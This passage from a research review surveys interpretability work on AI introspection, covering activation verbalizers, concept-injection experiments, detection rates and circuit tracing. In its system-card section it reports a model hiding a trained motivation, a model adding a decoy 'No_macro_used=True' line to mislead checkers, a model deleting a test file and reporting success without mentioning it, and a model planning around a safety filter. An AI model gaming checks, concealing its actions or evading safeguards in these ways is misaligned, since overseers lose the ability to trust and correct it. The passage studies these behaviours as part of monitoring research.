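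The same paper also reports a test of the tool on a model with a hidden motivation. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which had supposedly found that the programs that score answers during training share 52 odd preferences, including one for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to act on most of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent, itself a Claude model, had to find out why the model behaved strangely.

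With natural language autoencoders, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of audits without seeing the data that had implanted the motivation, compared with under 3% when it had other tools for reading activations instead. When it could search the documents containing the invented study, it did well with searching alone, and the autoencoders' descriptions added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, as descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual preferences but never the scoring programs behind them.

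### Readings in system cards

By April 2026, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that included readings like these. Anthropic applied a verbalizer to the start of each of the model's turns in its automated safety tests. About 7.6% of turns showed signs that the model suspected it was being tested, and in most of these it had not said so. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real programming sessions at the company, about 0.3% of turns showed such signs.

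The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes differed from what the model had written. In one training task, the model had to avoid macros, which are small programs that automate steps in a document. It used one anyway and added a line to its script, `No_macro_used=True`, that did nothing. The model wrote nothing about being graded, but the verbalizer described the line as a signal to "potential checkers" and a trick to hide the script's intent. In another task, the model was told not to modify test files. It deleted one and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions of its internal activity after the deletion referred to worry about being penalized for it.

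In the deletion case, Anthropic's sparse autoencoder had an active feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for thoughts about grading. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer, because the theme of grading recurred across about a tenth of the tokens, and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. Anthropic may well be right, but it did not test whether these apparent thoughts about grading affected what the model did.

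The tools also gave different impressions of a third case. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a way for the user to add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation became active, while the verbalizer described the plan as legitimate. Anthropic considers these results compatible because the features could reflect that the model was getting around a check without reflecting a belief that this was wrong. An auditor with only one of the tools might have judged the model more harshly or more leniently.

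It is harder to tell how much such readings affect a release. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available, but it attributes this largely to the model's hacking abilities. The readings affected training more directly, as the company sometimes fixed problems that its feature monitoring had found.

They also help the company judge how far it can trust its other tests. In the blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues removed Sonnet 4.5's word vectors for ideas such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The number of runs in which the model attempted blackmail rose from 0 of 180 to 13. When Anthropic suppressed patterns linked to evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly in the form of cooperating with people who wanted to misuse the model. Even then, the model misbehaved less than the previous two Claude models did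 without any suppression. Developers can use such results to estimate how much a model's good test scores depend on its suspecting that it is being tested.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places its analysis of model internals in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but attributed the change to a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also found that the new model was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If models get better at this, developers will have more reason to want readings that don't depend on what the model writes.

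### Whether the verbalizer is diagnosing itself

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, but training changes its weights, so its descriptions are one model's reports on another model's activations rather than self-reports. The verbalizer doesn't receive the conversation that produced the activation, and its description doesn't go back to the target. Once the activations are recorded, the verbalizer can describe them without the target.

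Song and colleagues defend a definition of introspection that requires some form of privileged access. The verbalizer has none, because anyone with the recorded activation and a copy of the verbalizer can get the same kind of description. It is closer to the intact model that Fan and colleagues used to examine a damaged copy. The verbalizer's work would not count as self-diagnosis in any ordinary sense unless software at least returned the description to the target model while it was running. Some researchers instead train add-on weights, called adapters, that make a model describe its own training.

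A practical advantage of starting from a copy is that it has less to learn, because its layers already process activations much like the target's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that the copy may be honest even when the target would not be, because its training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. They acknowledge that this is speculation so far.

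A copy also shares the target's knowledge, which can make its descriptions harder to interpret. In the experiment with the hidden motivation, the verbalizer sometimes named the invented Oxford study, although none of the texts used to train it as a verbalizer mentioned the study. It started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had already learned about the study. The activation may have represented the study itself, or it may have contained only a hint, with the verbalizer supplying the name from memory. Either result helps an auditor looking for the motivation, but the ambiguity is a problem for a researcher who wants to know what one activation contained. If the target can't put some fact about itself into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, its copy may not be able to either.

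### How researchers corroborate a reading

One way to check such a tool is to change the situation and see whether the reading changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment and wanted help with the result. Signs of evaluation awareness became rarer or stayed the same in all eleven tests, though some of the differences could be due to chance. The signs became more common when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being in a test.

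Researchers can also test a description by editing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The verbalizer had indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to end its couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. About half the time, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house". Editing a random or irrelevant description would be unlikely to have this effect. A failure would have been harder to interpret, since the model might have stored the plan in another layer or spread it over several tokens.

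A second tool can help if it works differently from the first. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem using a calculator tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its internal activity suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone. They then traced which features had influenced the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 had been active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than a feature for the tool's 92 did. This supports the descriptions' account of the arithmetic, but not necessarily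 the researchers' conclusion about the model's intentions.

The most convincing confirmation came from the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model used it, as if the model had concluded that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

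## Experiments that alter a model's activity and ask whether it noticed

In some experiments, researchers change a model's activations and then ask the model whether anything is unusual. Since they know what they changed, they can check whether the answer is right. Probes, lenses and verbalizers, by contrast, read a model's activations without asking the model anything.

### How concept injection works

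Lindsey starts by finding the activation pattern for a concept, such as dust. He gives the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and records the activation at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He does the same for many other words and subtracts their average, which removes whatever all such prompts have in common. The result is the concept vector *v*. While the model runs on a different prompt, software adds this vector to the activation *h* at the same layer:

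*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *v*.

The number *α* sets the strength. If *h* is (3, 1), *v* is (0.5, −1) and *α* is 2, the altered activation is (4, −1).

The new prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The injection begins just before the question and continues through the reply. A sham trial uses the same prompt without an injection.

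Another language model grades the replies. A reply succeeds only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought, identifies the concept, and makes the report before using the concept's name. The last condition excludes replies in which the model could have worked out the answer by reading its own words. In one such reply, Claude Opus 4.1 denied any injection, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

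Lindsey tested 50 concepts at many layers and strengths. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials when he injected the concept about two thirds of the way through the model at moderate strength. The models usually didn't report weaker injections. With stronger injections, the concept dominated the reply. For example, a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. None of the publicly released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Some versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests often did report one, and the concepts that one such version of Opus 4 most often falsely reported were "apple" and "elephant".

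The 20% figure comes from the best setting, so it is close to the highest rate this method produced in these models. It also depended on explaining the experiment to the model. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection had any apparent connection to the injected concept. The model did much worse on this question, which is much closer to what a user means by a self-diagnostic.

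One possible explanation for the successes is that the injection makes the model more likely to mention the concept, and claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to do that. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported the injection in 9 of 50 trials. It had more trouble detecting vectors that pointed in random directions. These had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual setting, and even then it reported only 9 of 100.

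### Words put in the model's mouth

Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell its own output from words that someone else has inserted. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in its reply. When Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say this, it usually called the word an accident.

Opus 4.1 could have reached this answer by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" was an unlikely response. To find out whether it also used its earlier activations, Lindsey ran the conversation again and added the "bread" vector while the model read the sentence, before it reached the inserted word. The text was unchanged, but Opus 4.1 said less often that the word was unintended. In some replies it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Adding the vector for an unrelated word did not have the same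 effect, and neither did adding the "bread" vector only after the inserted word.

So the model's judgement about its own output depends partly on stored activations from before that output. This is good evidence of a link between internal states and self-reports, but the injection also made the model falsely report that it had chosen a word. The injection worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the model, earlier than in the main experiment, and Lindsey concludes that the abilities tested in the two experiments probably rely on different mechanisms.

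### A general shift towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes, whatever the question. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They injected a concept while the model read a sentence, asked whether it had detected a thought there, and compared the model's scores for "YES" and "NO". Without an injection, "NO" scored 3.96 points higher than "YES". The strongest injection at the first layer moved the difference 3.19 points towards "YES", which looks like detection.

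The researchers then repeated the injections and asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The difference moved 3.22 points towards "YES". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999, and the average gap between them was close to zero. The injection had made the model more inclined to answer "YES" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same pattern with the same correlation, so it may not be independent confirmation.

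Lindsey had already asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions under injection, and it did not answer "yes" more often. The artefact therefore explains the small Llama model's apparent success but not necessarily Claude's. However, Lindsey counted answers instead of comparing scores, so his check could have missed a push towards "yes" that was too weak to change the answer to an easy factual question but strong enough to change the answer to an uncertain one.

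Hahami and colleagues got very different results from tasks in which saying yes doesn't help. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they injected concepts into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both results came from injections in the first few layers, which leave the model more layers in which to process the change. With injections in later layers, accuracy fell to about chance.

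In these tasks, the prompt tells the model there is an injection, so the model can't falsely report one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* avoids this by letting the model name one of ten positions or answer "none". A model that can find the altered sentence when told to look for one might not report it unprompted.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

Much larger open models come closer to Lindsey's results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent replies, Qwen reported an injection up to 53.9% of the time but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and the two peaks came at different layers. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for reporting an injection and 12.9% for naming the concept.

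When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, rather than words similar to the injected concept. If a model could partly identify that concept, its mistakes should resemble it, as "ocean" resembles "river". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They attribute the correct names to ordinary steering, since adding the vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread".

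A second experiment separated detection from naming. In the original prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." Lederman and Mahowald replaced this with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Neither model ever reported an injection when there was none, even with the out-of-place word in the prompt.

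The detection rates probably overstate how often the model noticed an injection. At a layer and strength where Qwen detected injections well, it also claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection, so a tendency to agree with absurd claims doesn't fully explain the detections. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

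### When the injection ends before the question

In the experiments with Claude and the largest open models, the injection was still active while the model answered, so it could have influenced the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the scripted first exchange of a conversation. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether it detected one. Only the stored keys and values from the first exchange could carry any trace of the injection.

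When the prompt simply described the experiment, the model's average probability of answering yes was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how information in the cache can reach later computation and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. Sampling a few answers to the original prompt would have suggested that the model could not detect injections.

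Nobody can yet predict which prompt will work. The researchers tried 24 prompts and scored each by averaging the model's accuracy on injected and sham trials. The scores ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 84%. The best prompt asked vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient and included filler text in place of the informative document. A prompt that wrongly said the researchers had changed the model's weights did about as well as the correct description, so the model apparently couldn't tell what kind of change it had undergone. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so the model was more likely to say yes when there was no injection than when there was one.

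The control questions partly support the objection to counting answers to easy questions. Injections barely affected answers to clear factual questions, but they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several of the 24 conditions, this shift was larger than the shift for the question about injection. An increase in "yes" can therefore come from uncertainty.

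Other results are harder to explain by uncertainty. The model was given a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts. Its late-layer activations indicated the right number well above chance for several of them, including "programming" and "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". The correct number changed with each shuffle, so a tendency to write the concept's name could not have produced this result.

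### Strange prompts and strange activations

A model that says it detects an injected thought might be responding to anything odd. Singh and colleagues tested this with a "gaslight" condition. They left the activations alone and used a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms on ordinary sham trials. But they often called gaslight trials injections too. This mistake alone doesn't count much against them, because the prompt had put the concept in their activations and they had no better answer available. The researchers therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while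 Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

For self-diagnosis, this confusion matters more than whether such a report counts as introspection. A model that can't distinguish an unusual request from a change to its own computation will raise false alarms about unusual requests, which users often send. The Claude models might do better, but Singh and colleagues could not test the version Lindsey used because outsiders can't access its activations.

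Models that process images make a related mistake. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into six of them and asked each model what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was. With a blank grey image, Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 44.7% of the injections. In 34.7% of trials, it also named the concept without claiming to see it in the image. It gave only 3 false alarms in 972 sham trials.

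With the same injection, Gemma named the exact concept in 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but in only 3.3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. This counts against the view that naming the concept is only a side effect of steering. None of the other models for which this comparison was possible showed the same advantage.

However, Gemma's performance was fragile. When the image showed an unrelated object, detection fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, and Gemma almost never named the injected object correctly. When the injection was twice as strong, Gemma said it *saw* the injected object 51% of the time. With one rewording of the prompt, it reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects even though the researchers had injected nothing. It then named associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog.

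### Models that reported nothing

The eight open models that Ferrara found unable to detect changes have 0.5 to 15 billion weights. His tests differ from concept injection in that the models worked on ordinary benchmark questions, the changes didn't represent a concept the models could name, and the models had to report in a fixed format whether their computation had changed. He compared each altered run with a sham run on the same question.

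The most precise estimate comes from 11,216 such pairs in two models with about 7 billion weights each. The AUROC was about 0.5007, so a monitor using the models' answers to pick the altered run in each pair would be right about 50.07% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison across all eight models had only 508 usable pairs, and its average result was also at chance.

His probes detected the change in these two models with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. When he applied them to later layers, closer to the answer, they made no errors on 48 test cases. He also trained a copy of one model to report such changes, and it succeeded, so the test could register a correct report.

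The null result partly reflects how a model turns a weak signal into a yes or a no. Qwen2.5-7B said that nothing had changed on essentially every trial, so its answers could not distinguish altered runs from unaltered ones. Its stated confidence, however, was lower in altered runs, with an AUROC of 0.647. Some other models often gave unreadable answers. When Ferrara counted these as showing no sign of detection instead of dropping them, the pooled estimate moved by 32 times its own size and changed sign. That estimate is too fragile to be evidence of even a slight ability.

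In a later study, *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether models report a change that clearly affects what they do. While three open models carried out neutral tasks, he added a "pain direction" to their activations. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found this direction by comparing activations on descriptions of pain with those on descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara then asked the models whether anything had changed and offered five answers: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing.

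The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, never named pain in 2,880 trials. Even when the direction stayed on during the question, at about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of replies. Yet a probe at the point where the report begins distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The direction also influenced choices. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B chose deletion 80% to 83% of the time when Ferrara added the pain direction, but only 16% to 29% of the time when he added a sadness direction instead.

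The label "pain" may not fit the direction. In a check on Llama 3.1 8B, the direction made the model write words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but never words for physical pain. A model could therefore have been right not to choose "pain". The answer that nothing had changed is harder to defend, and Qwen2.5-32B gave it in all 17,640 of its reports before any additional training. The study shows that a change can alter a model's decisions without appearing in its self-report, and a safety monitor would most want to know about such changes. The study doesn't establish that a model felt anything.

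### Random noise and missing numbers

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) used changes that carry no meaning. This makes it the closest of these studies to damage detection, because a failing chip or a damaged weight is unlikely to add a pattern for "bread" to a model's activations. The researchers tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion weights.

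Dropout sets each number to zero with probability *p* and divides the remaining ones by 1 − *p*, which keeps each number's expected value the same. With *p* = 0.5, for example, (2, −1, 4, 3) might become (4, 0, 8, 0). Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to every number. The researchers applied one or the other at every layer, but only while the model read a particular sentence of the prompt.

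In the easiest task, the models read two sentences and had to say which one the researchers had disturbed. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models were right at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%, where guessing would give 50%. Over a wide range of strengths, the models could still correctly answer other questions, such as which sentence was about animals, so they were not just picking the disturbed sentence regardless of the question.

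The models varied greatly in how much dropout they needed before they could locate it better than chance. Qwen3.8-27B began to do so when dropout removed just over 1% of its activations, while Seed-OSS-36B was still guessing at 36%.

The researchers also showed each model a single sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it. The worst model gave false alarms 12.6% of the time. At the strongest disturbances that still left the models able to answer simple questions, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for noise. A general shift towards answering yes can't explain this, because no model answered yes more than 17.1% of the time to questions such as whether an English sentence was in French.

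Identifying the type of disturbance was much harder. Qwen3-32B almost always answered "dropout", so it was right 95.8% of the time for the weakest dropout but only 14.5% for the strongest noise. When the options were renamed "masking" and "jitter", it identified noise correctly up to 86.7% of the time. Only this model and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate for both types as the disturbance grew stronger. Most of the models improved when the prompt included labelled examples.

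Real damage would usually be harder for a model to report than these disturbances, because a faulty weight affects every forward pass and would leave the model no undisturbed text for comparison. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest testing quantization next, which would be closer to the faults engineers encounter.

### Why the results differ

The largest contradiction probably comes from how the question is asked. To answer yes or no, a model needs a standard for how much disturbance is normal, and its training may have made it less likely to report anything unusual. When it compares two or ten sentences, it can use the undisturbed ones as the standard. This would explain why Llama 3.1 8B failed at yes-or-no detection but found the altered sentence 88% of the time. Olmo 3.1 32B, one of the models Fornasiere and colleagues tested, also located disturbances well but rarely reported that one had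 occurred.

Size seems to matter less consistently. The 8-billion-weight Llama model failed the yes-or-no test that the 70- and 405-billion-weight Llama models passed. But Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in Singh and colleagues' tests, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got 88.6% accuracy from a model of the same name and size when the prompt included the informative document. The two studies also injected concepts differently, so the prompt may not be the only reason for the gap. Among the Claude models, Lindsey found that Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but otherwise found no strong link between general ability and success.

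Detection also depends on the kind of change. Gemma detected 44.7% of injected concepts but none of 150 random directions of the same relative strength. This fits Ferrara's null results for changes without a concept, but it seems to conflict with the high detection rates that Fornasiere and colleagues found for random noise. They disturbed many layers at once and went up to the strength at which simple comprehension began to suffer, while Ferrara's main tests changed a single layer. No one has yet tested both kinds of disturbance on the same models with the same prompt.

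Some of the differences come from scoring. The 53.9% for Qwen3-235B includes any coherent claim of detection, whereas Lindsey's 20% includes only those that also name the right concept. The rates of correct naming are more comparable, at 13.9% for Qwen, about 20% for Claude and 34.7% for Gemma. All three come from favourable layers and strengths. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose theirs using 50 concepts and then tested 100 new ones. Gemma scored 38% on the first set and 33% on the second. Selection therefore inflated their result only slightly, but it could inflate results more in studies that report the best of many settings without testing it on new concepts.

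### What one report would be worth

Even a model that detects changes fairly well may give mostly false reports if changes are rare. Suppose something alters one run in 1,000, and the model reports 20% of altered runs, as Opus 4.1 did at the best setting. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are altered and the model reports 20 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, it also reports about 3,000 of the 99,900 normal runs, so only about one report in 150 is true. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it gives about 100 false reports, and about one report in six is true.

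In general, if *π* is the share of altered runs, *H* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

share of reports that are true = *πH* / (*πH* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

When changes are rare, the result depends heavily on *F*, which most of these experiments measured only roughly. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have no false alarms in 100 sham trials about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so Lindsey's result of no false alarms can't rule out a rate of about 3%. Ferrara makes the same point about his trained model, which made no errors in 100 sham trials. The table's last column gives the false-alarm rate at which a result as good as the one observed would occur 5% of the time.

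| Experiment | False alarms in sham trials | Rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | 0 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | 0 of 50 | 5.8% |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | 3 of 972 | 0.8% |

Gemma's measured rates of 44.7% detection and 0.3% false alarms would give about 45 true reports and 308 false ones, so one report in eight would be true. These rates apply only to the tested prompts. The reworded prompt produced false reports for 93% of pictures, which would make the reports worthless. The open question about "anything unusual", with 42% detection and 20% false alarms, would give 42 true reports and almost 20,000 false ones.

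An engineer learns little when a model doesn't report an alteration, as with any self-check that faulty models usually pass. If the model detects 20% of alterations and raises false alarms on 3% of unaltered runs, the lack of a report lowers the chance that a run was altered only from 0.1% to about 0.08%.

Repeating the question could help if a fault affects every run on a server. At the same rates, 100 independent runs would produce about 3 reports on a healthy server and 20 on a faulty one. An engineer who investigated if at least 10 runs produced reports would wrongly suspect a healthy server about once in 1,000 checks and miss a faulty one about twice in 1,000. This assumes that the model detects the fault as often as Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts, which nobody has shown for a real fault. Repeating the question would not help with a model such as Qwen2.5-7B, whose answer was that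 nothing had changed whether or not Ferrara had altered its activations.

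## How a change inside the model becomes a report

When a model correctly says that someone has altered its activations, the alteration must have set off a chain of computations that ends in the word "yes". A probe can find places in the model that carry information about the alteration, but the model may never use that information. To find the parts that produce the report, researchers change parts of the model, one by one or in groups, and see whether the answer changes.

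### Activation patching

The usual method is activation patching. Researchers run the model on the same prompt with and without an injected concept and save each component's output. They then repeat one run, replace a component's output with the one saved from the other run, and let the rest of the computation continue.

Suppose the model says "yes" in the injected run and "no" in the normal one, and a component outputs 0.2 in the first and 5 in the second. Setting it back to 5 during an injected run tests whether the report depends on the change in this component. Setting it to 0.2 during a normal run tests whether that change alone produces a report. A component can fail both tests and still contribute, because other components may do the same job, so researchers often patch whole groups at once.

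### A default "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B answers Lindsey's question about injected thoughts. They injected concepts at layer 37 of 62, and the model reported 39.0% of them. Each layer contains attention and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Resetting the MLP in layer 45 to its normal output cut detection to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer, while resetting whole attention layers had little effect.

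The researchers then split the MLPs' work into features, using tools similar to sparse autoencoders. They picked out the 200 features that push hardest towards "No", which are most active when there is no injection, and called them gates. When they reset the gates to their normal values during injected runs, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the lower values from injected runs into normal runs, the model reported nonexistent injections up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the 200 features that push hardest towards "Yes" made no meaningful difference. An injection apparently leads the model to say "Yes" by suppressing the features that push it towards "No".

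Features in earlier layers, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers, suppress the gates. Each becomes more active as an injection in its preferred direction gets stronger. One responds to geological terms and becomes active when the injected concept is "granite", while others respond to interjections. Each contributes so little that the researchers had to reset about 441,000 of them to reduce detection from 38.6% to 13.8%.

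A simplified formula shows how the two kinds of feature work together:

gate = max(0, *b* − *e*₁ − *e*₂ − …),

where *b* is the gate's normal activity and each *e* is the activity of one carrier. Let *x* be the strength of an injection along some direction, and suppose that one carrier responds to positive values and another to negative ones, so that *e*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *e*₂ = max(0, −*x*). With *b* = 5, injections of +4 and −4 both reduce the gate to 1. The real gates behave much like this, with activity that peaks when there is no injection and falls on both sides.

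The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported both injections. This counts against the idea that the model detects some concept vectors only because they happen to push it towards "yes", since reversing such a vector would reverse the push.

### When in training the ability appears

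OLMo 3.1 32B is useful for studying where this ability comes from because its developer published the weights from each stage of training. After the main training, and after fine-tuning on example answers, the model often reported injections, but at least as often when there were none. It first distinguished cases with injections from those without after direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. False alarms fell to about zero, while some correct detections remained.

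Macar and colleagues repeated this stage with 5,000 pairs of ordinary replies. The detection rate was then 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. When they randomly decided which reply in each pair counted as better, this gap shrank to 0.6 points. When they fine-tuned the model on the better replies alone, it reported injections less often in injected runs than in normal ones. The contrast between replies therefore seems to matter, though the researchers don't know why. It may not be the whole explanation, because DPO on Gemma's base model, the version before any such fine-tuning, produced a gap of at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for the version Google released.

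Injections suppress Gemma's strongest gate much less in the base model, so preference training may create the default "no" that an injection has to overcome.

Weakening this default can make a model report injections far more often. The researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that underlies its refusals of harmful requests. With a weaker injection than before, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. If one run in 1,000 had an injection, fewer than 1% of this model's reports of one would be true. The gates still worked as before, so they are not simply part of the refusal mechanism.

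The researchers got a better result by training a single vector and adding it to the model's activations on every run. On 100 concepts not used in training, it raised detection by 74.7 points without causing any false alarms. But it made the model worse at other kinds of self-report. The model detected words that someone else had put in its replies 16.1% of the time, down from 36.3%. On one benchmark, it acknowledged hints that had changed its answers 21.5% of the time, down from 37.5%. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly makes the model more assertive, so the gain in detection doesn't indicate better self-knowledge in general.

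### Whether to report and where

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, by Zou, Sun and colleagues, separates a model's decision to report a change from its choice of where the change occurred. The prompt lists ten labelled words. Zou and colleagues either inject a concept at one of the words or change nothing, and the model must answer with the label of the changed word, or "none" if nothing changed. They take the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model can't use its own reply as a clue and no other model has to grade it.

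Attention layers consist of parallel units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The three models have between 768 and 1,152 heads. The researchers searched the middle layers for groups of 32 "gate heads" that together affect whether the model reports a position. They then patched heads individually and found one or two "router heads" in a later layer that strongly affect which position the model names.

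The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the words. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Condition and answer | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection: correct position | 54.5% | 44.3% | 65.9% |
| No injection: "none" | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
| Injection: "none" | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Injection, gate heads reset to normal: "none" | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
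| Gate heads reset, router heads given outputs from an injected run: "none" | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |

The first row overstates the models' general accuracy, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials. With concepts from the bottom of the final shortlist, accuracy was 2% to 21% when the labels were digits in order. The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the labels. When the digits were shuffled, Llama correctly answered "none" to only 4 of 30 unaltered prompts.

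The router heads seem to point to the altered word. After an injection, they attend more to the token just after it. When the researchers redirected this attention to the token after a different word, Qwen named that word's position in 63% of trials, Llama in 70% and Gemma in 36%. Gemma still named the original position in 28% of trials.

In the crossed experiment, the researchers started from a normal run and gave the two groups of heads outputs from injections at different positions, such as position 3 for the gate heads and position 7 for the router heads. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3% to 5%. The gate heads therefore help determine whether the models report something but have little influence on which position they name.

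Macar and colleagues found that no single head or attention layer was critical, which seems to conflict with these results. The difference probably comes from the tasks. To name one of ten words, a model has to carry information from that word to the position where it answers, and only attention can do this. In Lindsey's version, the injection continues through the question and the reply, so the disturbance is already present where the model answers. Zou and colleagues did not examine how MLPs process the signal after it arrives.

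### Information that does not reach the answer

A disturbance can influence a model's reply without making the model report it. When Macar and colleagues injected "irony", Gemma denied detecting any thought, then remarked that it felt a bit like a character in a philosophical joke. The gates may explain this. Even for concepts that the model never reports, such as "monuments", evidence carriers quieten the strongest gate, but not enough to produce a report. A similar threshold might explain why the Qwen model that Ferrara tested gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, even though its confidence was lower in altered runs, but nobody has looked for gates in that model.

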